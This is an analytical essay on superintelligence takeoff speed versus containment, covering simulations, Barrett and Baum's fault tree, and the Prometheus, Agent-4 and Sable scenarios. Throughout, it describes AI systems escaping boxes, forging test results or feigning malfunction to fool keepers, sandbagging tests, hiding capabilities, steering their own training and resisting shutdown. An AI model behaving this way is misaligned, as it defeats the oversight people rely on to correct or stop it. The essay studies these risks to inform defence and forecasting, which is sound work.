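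The first two scenarios produce what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. When the remaining tasks are easy, superintelligence gives only a 1.8-fold advantage, because the regular agent rarely wastes time either. When the search includes many useless ideas, the advantage grows to 7.5-fold because the regular agent becomes much slower, while the superintelligent agent takes about as long as before. Luuk concludes that intelligence gives a large advantage only in uncertain searches, and that in the physical world such searches require slow experiments.

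This is a good reply to anyone who treats a large advantage over people as proof of rapid progress, but a takeover can be quick without a large advantage in Luuk's sense. In the easy scenario, the superintelligent agent finishes after about 12 tests, or about 12 minutes if each test takes a minute. The regular agent could finish soon afterwards, but it may not want to take over the world.

Luuk also claims that the uncertainty that makes intelligence valuable limits how much it can achieve. An agent that always picked the best idea would have to know the results of its experiments in advance, so any real agent must do worse. That is true, but in his simulation the superintelligent agent takes only 2% to 12% longer than one that always picks the best idea. The nine-fold ceiling also depends on the values he chose. Against an agent that picks almost entirely at random, the ceiling is 1,000-fold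 and the largest advantage he observed was 82-fold. Nobody has measured which value would fit human researchers.

The length of the tests matters much more. The superintelligent agent in the physical scenario finishes after the equivalent of about ten tests, which could take ten days or ten years. Luuk keeps the length of each test fixed, though he accepts that better instruments could shorten later ones. If the first of ten tests produced an instrument that made the other nine ten times as fast, the total time would fall from 1,000 units to 190. Running independent tests in parallel could also save time. His argument is strongest for cases like a drug whose effects take years to appear, and weakest where a quick measurement can replace a slow one.

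### Takeovers without new technology

The argument about experiments does not apply if a system can take over with existing technology, as Luuk accepts. He describes a "disaster waiting to happen", in which something that could cause a catastrophe already exists and the system only needs to get past a barrier to reach it. He also describes a purely digital route, in which the system can test ideas at computer speed. He argues that people should defend against both by restricting control, for instance with physical keys and approvals from several independent people.

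In his simulation, such barriers make digital research take almost five times as long for the superintelligent agent but only 1.6 times as long for the regular agent, so he describes them as disproportionately effective against superintelligence. However, they delay the regular agent by more time, about 56 units compared with 41. If a digital test takes an hour, the superintelligent agent still finishes in just over two days.

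The simulated barriers also always hold. An agent can wait for approval but can't forge it, trick the person giving it or find a way around the check. In July and September 2026, OpenAI's models got past restrictions that the company had thought would hold, although they were much weaker than a set of physical keys. Luuk replies that a superintelligence would not necessarily find a fatal flaw in every system, because that depends on how people built the system. His model contains no defenders or competing AIs, so it can't show how a contest with them would end.

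A system might also gain power through people who already have some. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an AI-driven takeover is easier when the AIs help willing humans who start with a lot of power. If a president used a superintelligence to stage a coup and then lost control of the system, it could acquire an army and a police force without inventing new technology. How long this took would depend more on politics than on laboratory work. This would count as a takeover by the system only once the president could no longer overrule it.

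### What changes after years of containment

The slow steps could happen during containment, before the escape. Suppose the keepers in story B ask their system for better batteries and medicines, build what it designs and tell it the results. Over three years they might run hundreds of experiments for it, and some of the results could also be useful for a takeover. By the time it escapes, the system may already have the knowledge that Luuk expects it to acquire slowly. A system that became superintelligent on 4 March and escaped the same day would have had no such help. So if a takeover requires new physical technology, a quick one is easier to explain after long containment than after a hard takeoff.

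Defenders could use the same years to study how the system attacks simulated networks, repair the weaknesses it finds and build similar systems to guard against it. Governments could agree on who may order data centres to shut down, and power companies could practise running the grid by hand. In story A, people would have to make these preparations in the six days between the escape and the takeover, if they noticed the escape at all.

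But people may come to depend on a system while it is contained. If banks run software that it wrote and hospitals use treatments that it is still adjusting, shutting it down would disrupt both, and that software may contain weaknesses that only it knows about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that apparent success in aligning AI with human goals could make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have made people trust deterrence. The system would also have had years to study its keepers, including how they respond to an emergency.

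People can come to depend on a superintelligence before anyone recognizes it as one, but they can't prepare against it until someone does. During the first year of story B, before the keepers accept what they have, the outside world could come to rely on the system's work without anyone preparing for its escape. The two years after recognition give people a chance to catch up. If nobody ever recognizes the system as a superintelligence, long containment could leave people worse prepared than they were when it began. Similar guardian systems would help only if they stayed on the defenders' side, and systems trained in the same way as the contained system might share its goals.

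### What an outsider would see

In either story, people outside the laboratory might first learn of the system when payments fail, military networks stop responding or a government announces that it has accepted new terms. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their AI research without outsiders noticing. The public could therefore miss a three-year takeoff as easily as a three-day one.

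The public could also miss the escape if the system spent five years hiding on rented servers and recruiting allies before it took power.

Officials would have to respond without knowing which of these histories was true. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response. A developer that had held the system for three years might have test results, known weaknesses and similar systems to offer a real committee, while one surprised by a three-day takeoff would probably have very little.

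Observers could not tell from the speed of a takeover whether it followed a hard takeoff or the late escape of a contained superintelligence. If they initially think the two histories equally likely, and expect a takeover within a week in 60% of cases after either one, seeing such a takeover leaves the odds at even. The odds would move towards a hard takeoff if the lack of comparable defenders made quick takeovers more common after one, and towards late escape if years of preparation mattered more. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

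On Cotra's slow view, people would see unusually rapid progress in materials, robots or factories before AI had fully automated science. Years of such progress would be some evidence against a three-day takeoff. Not seeing it would be weaker evidence for one, because a closed facility can keep its system's work secret.

Only evidence from before the escape, such as the developer's test reports, can answer this question. A system that had taken over might be able to alter those reports, and its own account of its history would deserve little trust. But one reliable report showing that the system was already superintelligent in 2034 would rule out story A, which even a complete record of the week after the escape could not do.

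## Sorting the mixed cases

Story A combines a quick rise to superintelligence with no containment, and story B combines a slow rise with years of containment. Speed and containment can vary independently, so two more combinations are possible.

| | Nobody contains the superintelligence | Keepers contain it for a time |
|---|---|---|
| It rises in days | Story A | It rises inside a box from 1 to 4 March and escapes a year later |
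| It rises over years | It improves for three years on open networks, then stops obeying people | Story B |

A system can therefore fit both scenarios or neither. One that becomes superintelligent in three days inside a box and escapes a year later fits both, at least if hard takeoff is defined by speed. One that improves slowly on open networks fits neither. Its developer connects it to the internet from the start and sells it to everyone, and it overtakes people in one field after another until it no longer lets anyone switch it off. This case requires neither runaway growth nor a box that can hold a superintelligence for years, so it needs fewer demanding assumptions than the other three.

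Speed still affects the chance of containment, because keepers can't add restrictions during a rise that lasts three days. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 out of 100 takeoffs are hard, and that keepers contain the system in 10% of the hard ones and 40% of the slow ones. They would contain three systems after hard takeoffs and 28 after slow ones. Learning that keepers had contained a system would therefore lower the estimated chance that its takeoff was hard from 30% to about 10%.

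### Cases that need a ruling

Speed-only definitions of foom depend on how long a system takes to get from human level to superintelligence. Loss-of-control definitions, such as Yudkowsky's, require one system to quickly outgrow the world's ability to control it. The table applies both kinds of definition to six cases, with a slow rise taken to last three years.

| Case | Foom by speed alone? | Foom by loss of control? | Contained superintelligence? |
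|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in three days in a box, escapes a year later | Yes | Only if the box could not have held it | Only if the box could have held it |
| Escapes at human level, becomes superintelligent two days later | Yes | Yes | No |
| Escapes at human level, becomes superintelligent three years later | No | No | No |
| Rises slowly in a box, and nobody recognizes it before it escapes | No | No | Yes, but nobody knew |
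| Rises slowly in a box, and only its developer recognizes it | No | No | Yes, and the developer knew |
| Rises slowly in a box, and its keepers release it | No | No | Yes, until the release |

In the first case, a system's abilities rise quickly inside a box. If a foom is defined by loss of control, this counts as one only if the box fails to contain the system. Under a definition based on speed, it can be a foom even if the system stays contained.

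A system that escapes at human level has a contained period of zero. Its keepers also made a more ordinary mistake, since guards who could stop a capable human spy might have stopped this system. If it then becomes superintelligent within two days, the rise is a foom under both definitions. If the rise takes three years, people have still lost control of the system, but not because it quickly outgrew them. They could also still hunt it down for much of that time.

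This ruling is harder to apply when a system has been copied. One copy might escape at human level and improve on rented servers while the original improves inside the facility. Each copy then needs its own dates for escape and for reaching superintelligence, because the original could be a contained superintelligence for years even though the escaped copy never was.

Whether anyone recognized the system as a superintelligence doesn't affect whether a case is a foom, because neither definition depends on what anyone knew. But it does matter for judging the keepers. If nobody recognized the system, it would be wrong to say that the keepers had three years to decide what to do about a superintelligence. If only the developer recognized it, the public would first hear of it during the takeover and might well call the event a hard takeoff. That would be a mistake by either definition, and people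 could correct it using the developer's files.

If people choose to release the system, there is no escape to date, and the release doesn't change how fast the system's capabilities grew. People lose control later, if at all, on the day they can no longer switch the system off. The case is harder to classify if the system persuaded its keepers to release it. If it used honest arguments, the release was their decision, though perhaps a bad one. But if it forged the test results they relied on, it is better to call this an escape, because they never agreed to release the system they actually had.

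### Takeoff and containment in a fault tree

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system, such as a nuclear power station, could fail. The accident is at the top, with its possible causes on branches below. An "and" gate means all the causes under it must occur, and an "or" gate means one is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree to show how an AI that improves itself could cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

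- Superintelligence is possible through recursive self-improvement.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the system safe goals.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nobody deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" more broadly than usual, to mean any measure that prevents a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This includes limiting the takeoff so that no superintelligence appears, and confining a superintelligence once it exists. The tree has a separate branch for the failure of each.

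Both hard and soft takeoffs belong to the takeoff branch. Each can happen because the system gets more hardware, better hardware or better software. On the other branch, superintelligence containment fails if the developers never set any up or if the system escapes from it. Since speed and escape are on different branches, the tree can represent every combination in the two-by-two table.

In their April 2016 version, Barrett and Baum connect the two branches inconsistently. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" if superintelligence containment fails. But their next sentence, which is meant to restate this, requires that the AI becomes superintelligent "and" that nobody contains it. The two wordings give different answers in two of the four possible cases.

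| Do takeoff limits fail? | Does superintelligence containment fail? | Result with "or" | Result with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Containment holds | Containment holds |
| No | Yes | Containment fails | Containment holds |
| Yes | No | Containment fails | Containment holds |
| Yes | Yes | Containment fails | Containment fails |

The third row describes story B from 2033 to 2036, when the system is superintelligent and still in its box. With "or", containment would already have failed in 2033, and the system would have had a decisive strategic advantage while its keepers still held it. The second row describes a weak box and no superintelligence. With "or", that would also be a failure, although nothing dangerous exists. Only "and" allows for a contained superintelligence, and it is also the only reading that fits Barrett and Baum's definition of containment.

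The mistake is easy to make because "or" is the right word for success. Containment succeeds if the takeoff limits or the box holds, so it fails only if both fail. If takeoff limits have an 80% chance of failing and superintelligence containment independently has a 50% chance, the correct "and" gate in the tree gives a 40% chance of failure, while an "or" gate gives 90%.

A system that escapes at human level and becomes superintelligent outside fits the tree as a superintelligence that nobody ever contained. Barrett and Baum also count it as an escape if the system tricks its guards, or pretends to malfunction so that they temporarily switch off the restrictions. A deliberate release after years of successful containment doesn't fit either kind of failure, because the developers did contain the system and it didn't escape. The tree has no dates, so a system that escapes on its first day as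 a superintelligence takes the same path as one that escapes after three years.

### The numbers for Bostrom and Goertzel

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to their tree. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added some to compare the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The paper inferred the numbers from three disagreements in the two men's writings, and neither man supplied them himself.

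The disagreement about containment concerns the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Goertzel doubts that an AI below human intelligence could keep up such a deception, because lies quickly become complicated to maintain. He expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to hide them, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble". Goertzel also thinks that teaching an AI human values is hard but not extraordinarily hard, and that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values whatever their makers intended. Bostrom is more pessimistic on both points.

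| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe (product of the three) | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

The weights measure how far Baum and colleagues agree with Bostrom on each point, and the rest goes to Goertzel. For containment, the weighted value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. With equal weights for both men on every point, the total is 0.26, almost the same as 0.25.

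All these inputs are illustrative, so the 25% is an example of how to use the tree, not a forecast. Baum and colleagues treated the other three conditions in the tree as certain for convenience, although they think it far from guaranteed that anyone will build a seed AI. If the chance of that were one half, the total would fall from 25% to 13%. They also assume that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right on each point, when both could be wrong. They made the estimates with little effort and warn that some could be off by several orders of magnitude.

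In 2017 Baum and colleagues favoured the sordid stumble partly because the AIs of the time were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. That reason is weaker now, because by September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if the model secretly underperformed in tests. Even so, giving Bostrom 90% of the weight on containment instead of 10% would raise the total only from 25% to 29%, because Baum and colleagues had set the two men's values for containment just 0.1 apart.

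These numbers also aren't enough to determine how likely story B is. If containment has a 60% chance of failing, the other 40% includes both futures in which no superintelligence appears and futures in which keepers hold one. Separating the two would require a probability for each.

Baum and colleagues use the model to ask how strongly keepers should confine an AI. Stronger confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also make unsafe goals more likely by giving the AI less contact with people from whom it could learn human values. Bostrom has proposed a single international project whose scientists would live cut off from the world except for one carefully vetted channel. Goertzel prefers an open project in which the AI deals with many people as it develops. Baum and colleagues conclude that the best level of confinement depends on the balance between the two effects. They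 don't calculate it, because nobody knows how much stronger confinement changes either probability.

Bostrom and Goertzel may disagree because their estimates differ. On Bostrom's view, people already have a 90% chance of failing to make the goals safe, so stronger confinement can't raise that chance by much. Even if confinement made unsafe goals certain, it would reduce the total risk as long as it lowered the chance of containment failure from 60% to below 54%. On Goertzel's view, the chance of unsafe goals is only 40%, so confinement could raise it much more. If confinement made unsafe goals certain, it would have to lower the chance of containment failure from 50% to below 20% to reduce the total risk.

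Keepers might avoid some of this trade-off by putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical writing inside the box, as Baum and colleagues suggest. The AI could then study human values without contacting anyone. This would help less if the AI also needed people to correct its mistakes.

### Published scenarios on the five dates

Three well-known stories about superintelligence show how the dates can fall in different orders. The physicist Max Tegmark tells the story of an AI called Prometheus in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Nautilus reprints it as *The Last Invention of Man*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose most important system is Agent-4. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarises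 the story in detail.

| | Prometheus | Agent-4 | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human level (H) | Days or weeks after its launch | About July 2027 | About the time of its first big test |
| Superintelligence (S) | Within months of its launch | December 2027, if the company keeps going | Three years after it leaves the laboratory |
| Recognition (R) | Within months, by its makers | As its abilities grow, by the company | Not before the escape |
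| Escape (E) | None | None; the company shuts it down or deploys its successors | Soon after its release to customers |
| Takeover (T) | By its makers, over several years | By its successors in 2030, if the company keeps going | Before it becomes superintelligent |

Prometheus starts work at nine on a Friday morning, slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but much faster. By two in the afternoon it has redesigned itself several times and far exceeded their benchmarks. On Sunday, when it is learning to make films, its abilities are still narrow, but within months its makers treat it as a perfect oracle. It runs on computers with no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to a machine its makers control. When they run its programs elsewhere, they use a simulated computer that accepts one file, returns one file and then erases its memory. They refuse to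 sell games it could write, because games need full access to the player's computer.

The Nautilus extract belongs in the top right of the two-by-two table because Prometheus rises quickly inside a box, although its rise takes months rather than the few days in story A. Prometheus does not escape. Its makers use its inventions, films and political advice to take over the world, so humanity loses power to a small group of people who still control the machine. The story therefore shows how much a contained system can change the world when its keepers act on its answers. However, in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, Impett reports that Tegmark insists Prometheus would escape sooner or later.

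OpenBrain has AI that outdoes the best human programmers by March 2027 and announces in July that it has reached general intelligence. Agent-4 appears in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times the speed of human thought. If the company keeps going, superintelligence arrives in December. That is five months after the announcement and nine months after the superhuman programmer, compared with the 13 months that Davidson and Houlden considered.

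Agent-4 works on OpenBrain's own computers under the supervision of an older model, so it is only loosely contained. Its goals differ from the company's, and it is willing to scheme to achieve them. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, researchers discover that their AI has been lying about research that could expose this. OpenBrain must then choose between carrying on and going back to a less capable model. In one ending, described in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), it shuts Agent-4 down. In the other, people give Agent-4's successors more and more authority, and in 2030 those successors kill nearly everyone. This second ending involves a series of releases rather than an escape, and it takes much longer than the rise to superintelligence did.

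*AI 2027* also treats the ability to escape as separate from superintelligence. In January 2027, 11 months before superintelligence, OpenBrain's safety team finds that the much weaker Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, copying it in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. In July, OpenBrain sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. Both the theft and the release happen before anyone has to contain a superintelligence.

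Sable escapes first and becomes superintelligent much later. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. After an hour, the safety monitors can no longer interpret Sable's thinking. Sable decides it could achieve more without its restrictions and shapes its answers so that the next round of training will strengthen its plans. Days later, Galvanic releases it to corporate customers. Copies on the customers' networks then coordinate, steal Sable's files from Galvanic and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 processors.

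At first Sable can't safely improve itself, because training would change its goals and it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it gathers money and human helpers, sabotages rival AI projects and releases an engineered virus. Humanity depends on copies of a smaller version of Sable to find treatments, and Sable's robots replace workers who die. Three years after it leaves the laboratory, it finally understands its own thinking, improves itself repeatedly and quickly becomes superintelligent. People have already lost effective control by then.

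Under a definition based on speed, Sable's rise is not a hard takeoff if the clock starts at human level, but its last stage is one if the clock starts when the self-improvement begins. Sable was never a contained superintelligence by either measure. Yudkowsky is the writer most closely associated with foom, yet he and Soares deliberately built the central story of their book around a slow rise. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that they consider it entirely plausible that Sable could have become superintelligent at the start. That version would have been close to story A.

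Galvanic would have had trouble recognizing how capable Sable was in any case. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable could have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, during its first test, but held back because a proof would have attracted too much attention. Galvanic's test records would therefore show a useful new model that had proved a few modest theorems.

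### Forecasting questions about foom

Forecasting sites have to decide cases like these in advance, because people bet on the answers. On Manifold, where the bets use play money, Nathan asks whether AI will become superhuman before 2031, and whether humanity will be helpless if it has not solved AI safety first. *Sometime before 2031, AI is going to cross a generality threshold* separates "FOOM-during-training", in which an AI is superhuman as soon as it is built, from "FOOM-after-deployment".

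Whether a system becomes superintelligent during training or after deployment matters for containment. During training, it is still in its developer's facility, and the restrictions on training serve as its box. After deployment, it may be running on thousands of customers' computers, and its developer has no box to rely on. But Nathan applies the same rules to both cases when deciding the bet. The answer is YES if AI becomes strongly superhuman "by any means at any speed" and people prevent a catastrophe, or if an AI is clearly winning a war against humanity. It is NO if people still have a fighting chance in such a war.

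Nathan will also answer YES if people have successfully constrained a superhuman AI until the end of 2030, because they will have "temporarily" solved safety, although containment could still fail later. He admits this YES is unsatisfying. Story A, a boxed superintelligence and a slow takeoff that ends well could all produce the same answer. One commenter objected that this didn't sound like foom. The market gave YES a 26% chance, but that figure doesn't show how likely traders thought each outcome was.

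Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* uses a narrower test that does not mention containment. An AI must become superintelligent within six months of the first general intelligence, and a superintelligence must cause major social, political or environmental change within the same period. The second condition can give strange results for a boxed system, because the examples of major change include solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics or physics. The case could count as a fast takeoff if the system's keepers published its proofs, but not if they kept them secret.

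Asking separate questions about speed, containment and control would avoid these problems. A panel chosen in advance could settle those questions by applying the following rule to dated test records.

1. The takeoff is hard if the system goes from human level to superintelligence in 30 days or less, wherever it is running. The question must name the tests for both levels.
2. The system is a contained superintelligence if it spends at least 30 days as one under restrictions that its keepers had set up beforehand, without escaping or being free to leave.
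3. Containment ends in an escape if the system, or a working copy, acts outside its restrictions without permission and its keepers can't promptly regain control. It ends in a release if the people in charge permit it, unless the system deceived them about what they were permitting.
4. People have lost control if they can no longer shut the system down.
5. If the records can't settle one of these points, bets on that point are void. The panel can reopen it for two years if new records appear.

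A system that becomes superintelligent in three days inside secure containment and escapes a year later would count as a hard takeoff, a contained superintelligence and an escape. Sable would count only as an escape followed by a loss of control, as long as timing starts at human level. The two years allowed for new records are meant for cases where a superintelligence's keepers are late to recognize it. The 30-day limits are arbitrary, but traders would know them before betting.

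The requirement that the system is not free to leave will often be hard to verify, because a weak box can look the same as a strong one. A commenter on Nathan's question found it hard to imagine clear evidence of a contained superhuman AI that was capable of foom. Many bets on this point might therefore be void, which is better than paying out on a guess.

No rule can make people bet honestly on a takeover, because winnings would be worth little afterwards. The same commenter made this point about play money, but it also applies to real money. Prices are more informative for questions that the panel could settle while people are still in control, such as whether a developer will have a confirmed superintelligence in containment by 2031.

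### What each order leaves time for

In a hard takeoff, people have to finish their safeguards before the system reaches human level. Barrett and Baum say the same about the design of the seed AI, since nobody can adjust it once a hard takeoff begins. Developers might try to prove mathematically that its goals will not change as it improves. Such a proof could raise confidence without guaranteeing safety, and it would delay the launch. Other researchers would rather train the AI's goals as it develops, somewhat like raising a child, but that works only if the takeoff is slow. Developers can also prepare a box and a way to cut the power. In *AI 2027*, officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres in August, a month before Agent-4 appears.

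Barrett and Baum cite an argument that building a seed AI earlier would make its takeoff slower, because the AI would run on weaker hardware. People would then have more time during the takeoff, but less time beforehand to design safe goals.

While a superintelligence is contained, its keepers can study the actual system instead of guessing about it, strengthen its restrictions, and shut it down if they find something alarming. None of this is possible in a hard takeoff without containment. Barrett and Baum assume that people could no longer make a system's goals safe once it was superintelligent. If they are right, studying the system can help the keepers decide whether to keep or destroy it, and might help them design a safer successor, but it can't help them repair it. After a hard takeoff, the keepers have time for this work only if the box was ready beforehand.

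The main objection is that people may waste the time. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers have months to examine Agent-3 before Agent-4 arrives, but the company's attitude is that its methods seem to work and that critics must prove otherwise. When evidence of lying appears, it is frightening but speculative. A Chinese rival is only about two months behind, so the company has a strong reason to carry on rather than lose its lead to a three-month investigation. The scenario is fictional, but OpenAI's staff also saw early signs of unauthorised internet access in May 2026, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

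A busy system also leaves its keepers too little time to check its work. In *AI 2027*, people take several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one. If checking took four times as long as the work, keepers who let such a system work for a year could check only three months of its output in that year. They could keep up by running it a quarter of the time, but they would give up most of what they built it for.

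A contained period has value despite the objection, because even careless keepers can shut down a system they still control. But the objection does mean that the length of containment is a poor measure of safety. Suppose keepers have a 60% chance of finding a fatal danger during the contained period, and a 30% chance of acting on it if they find it. They would avert the catastrophe 18% of the time. Perfect tests would raise this only to 30%, while doubling the chance of acting to 60% would raise it to 36%. Keepers can improve their chance of acting by deciding in advance which findings will require a shutdown, and by giving someone outside the company the power to enforce that decision. They would have to do this before they depended on the system's work, and preferably before it was capable enough to argue with them about the decision.
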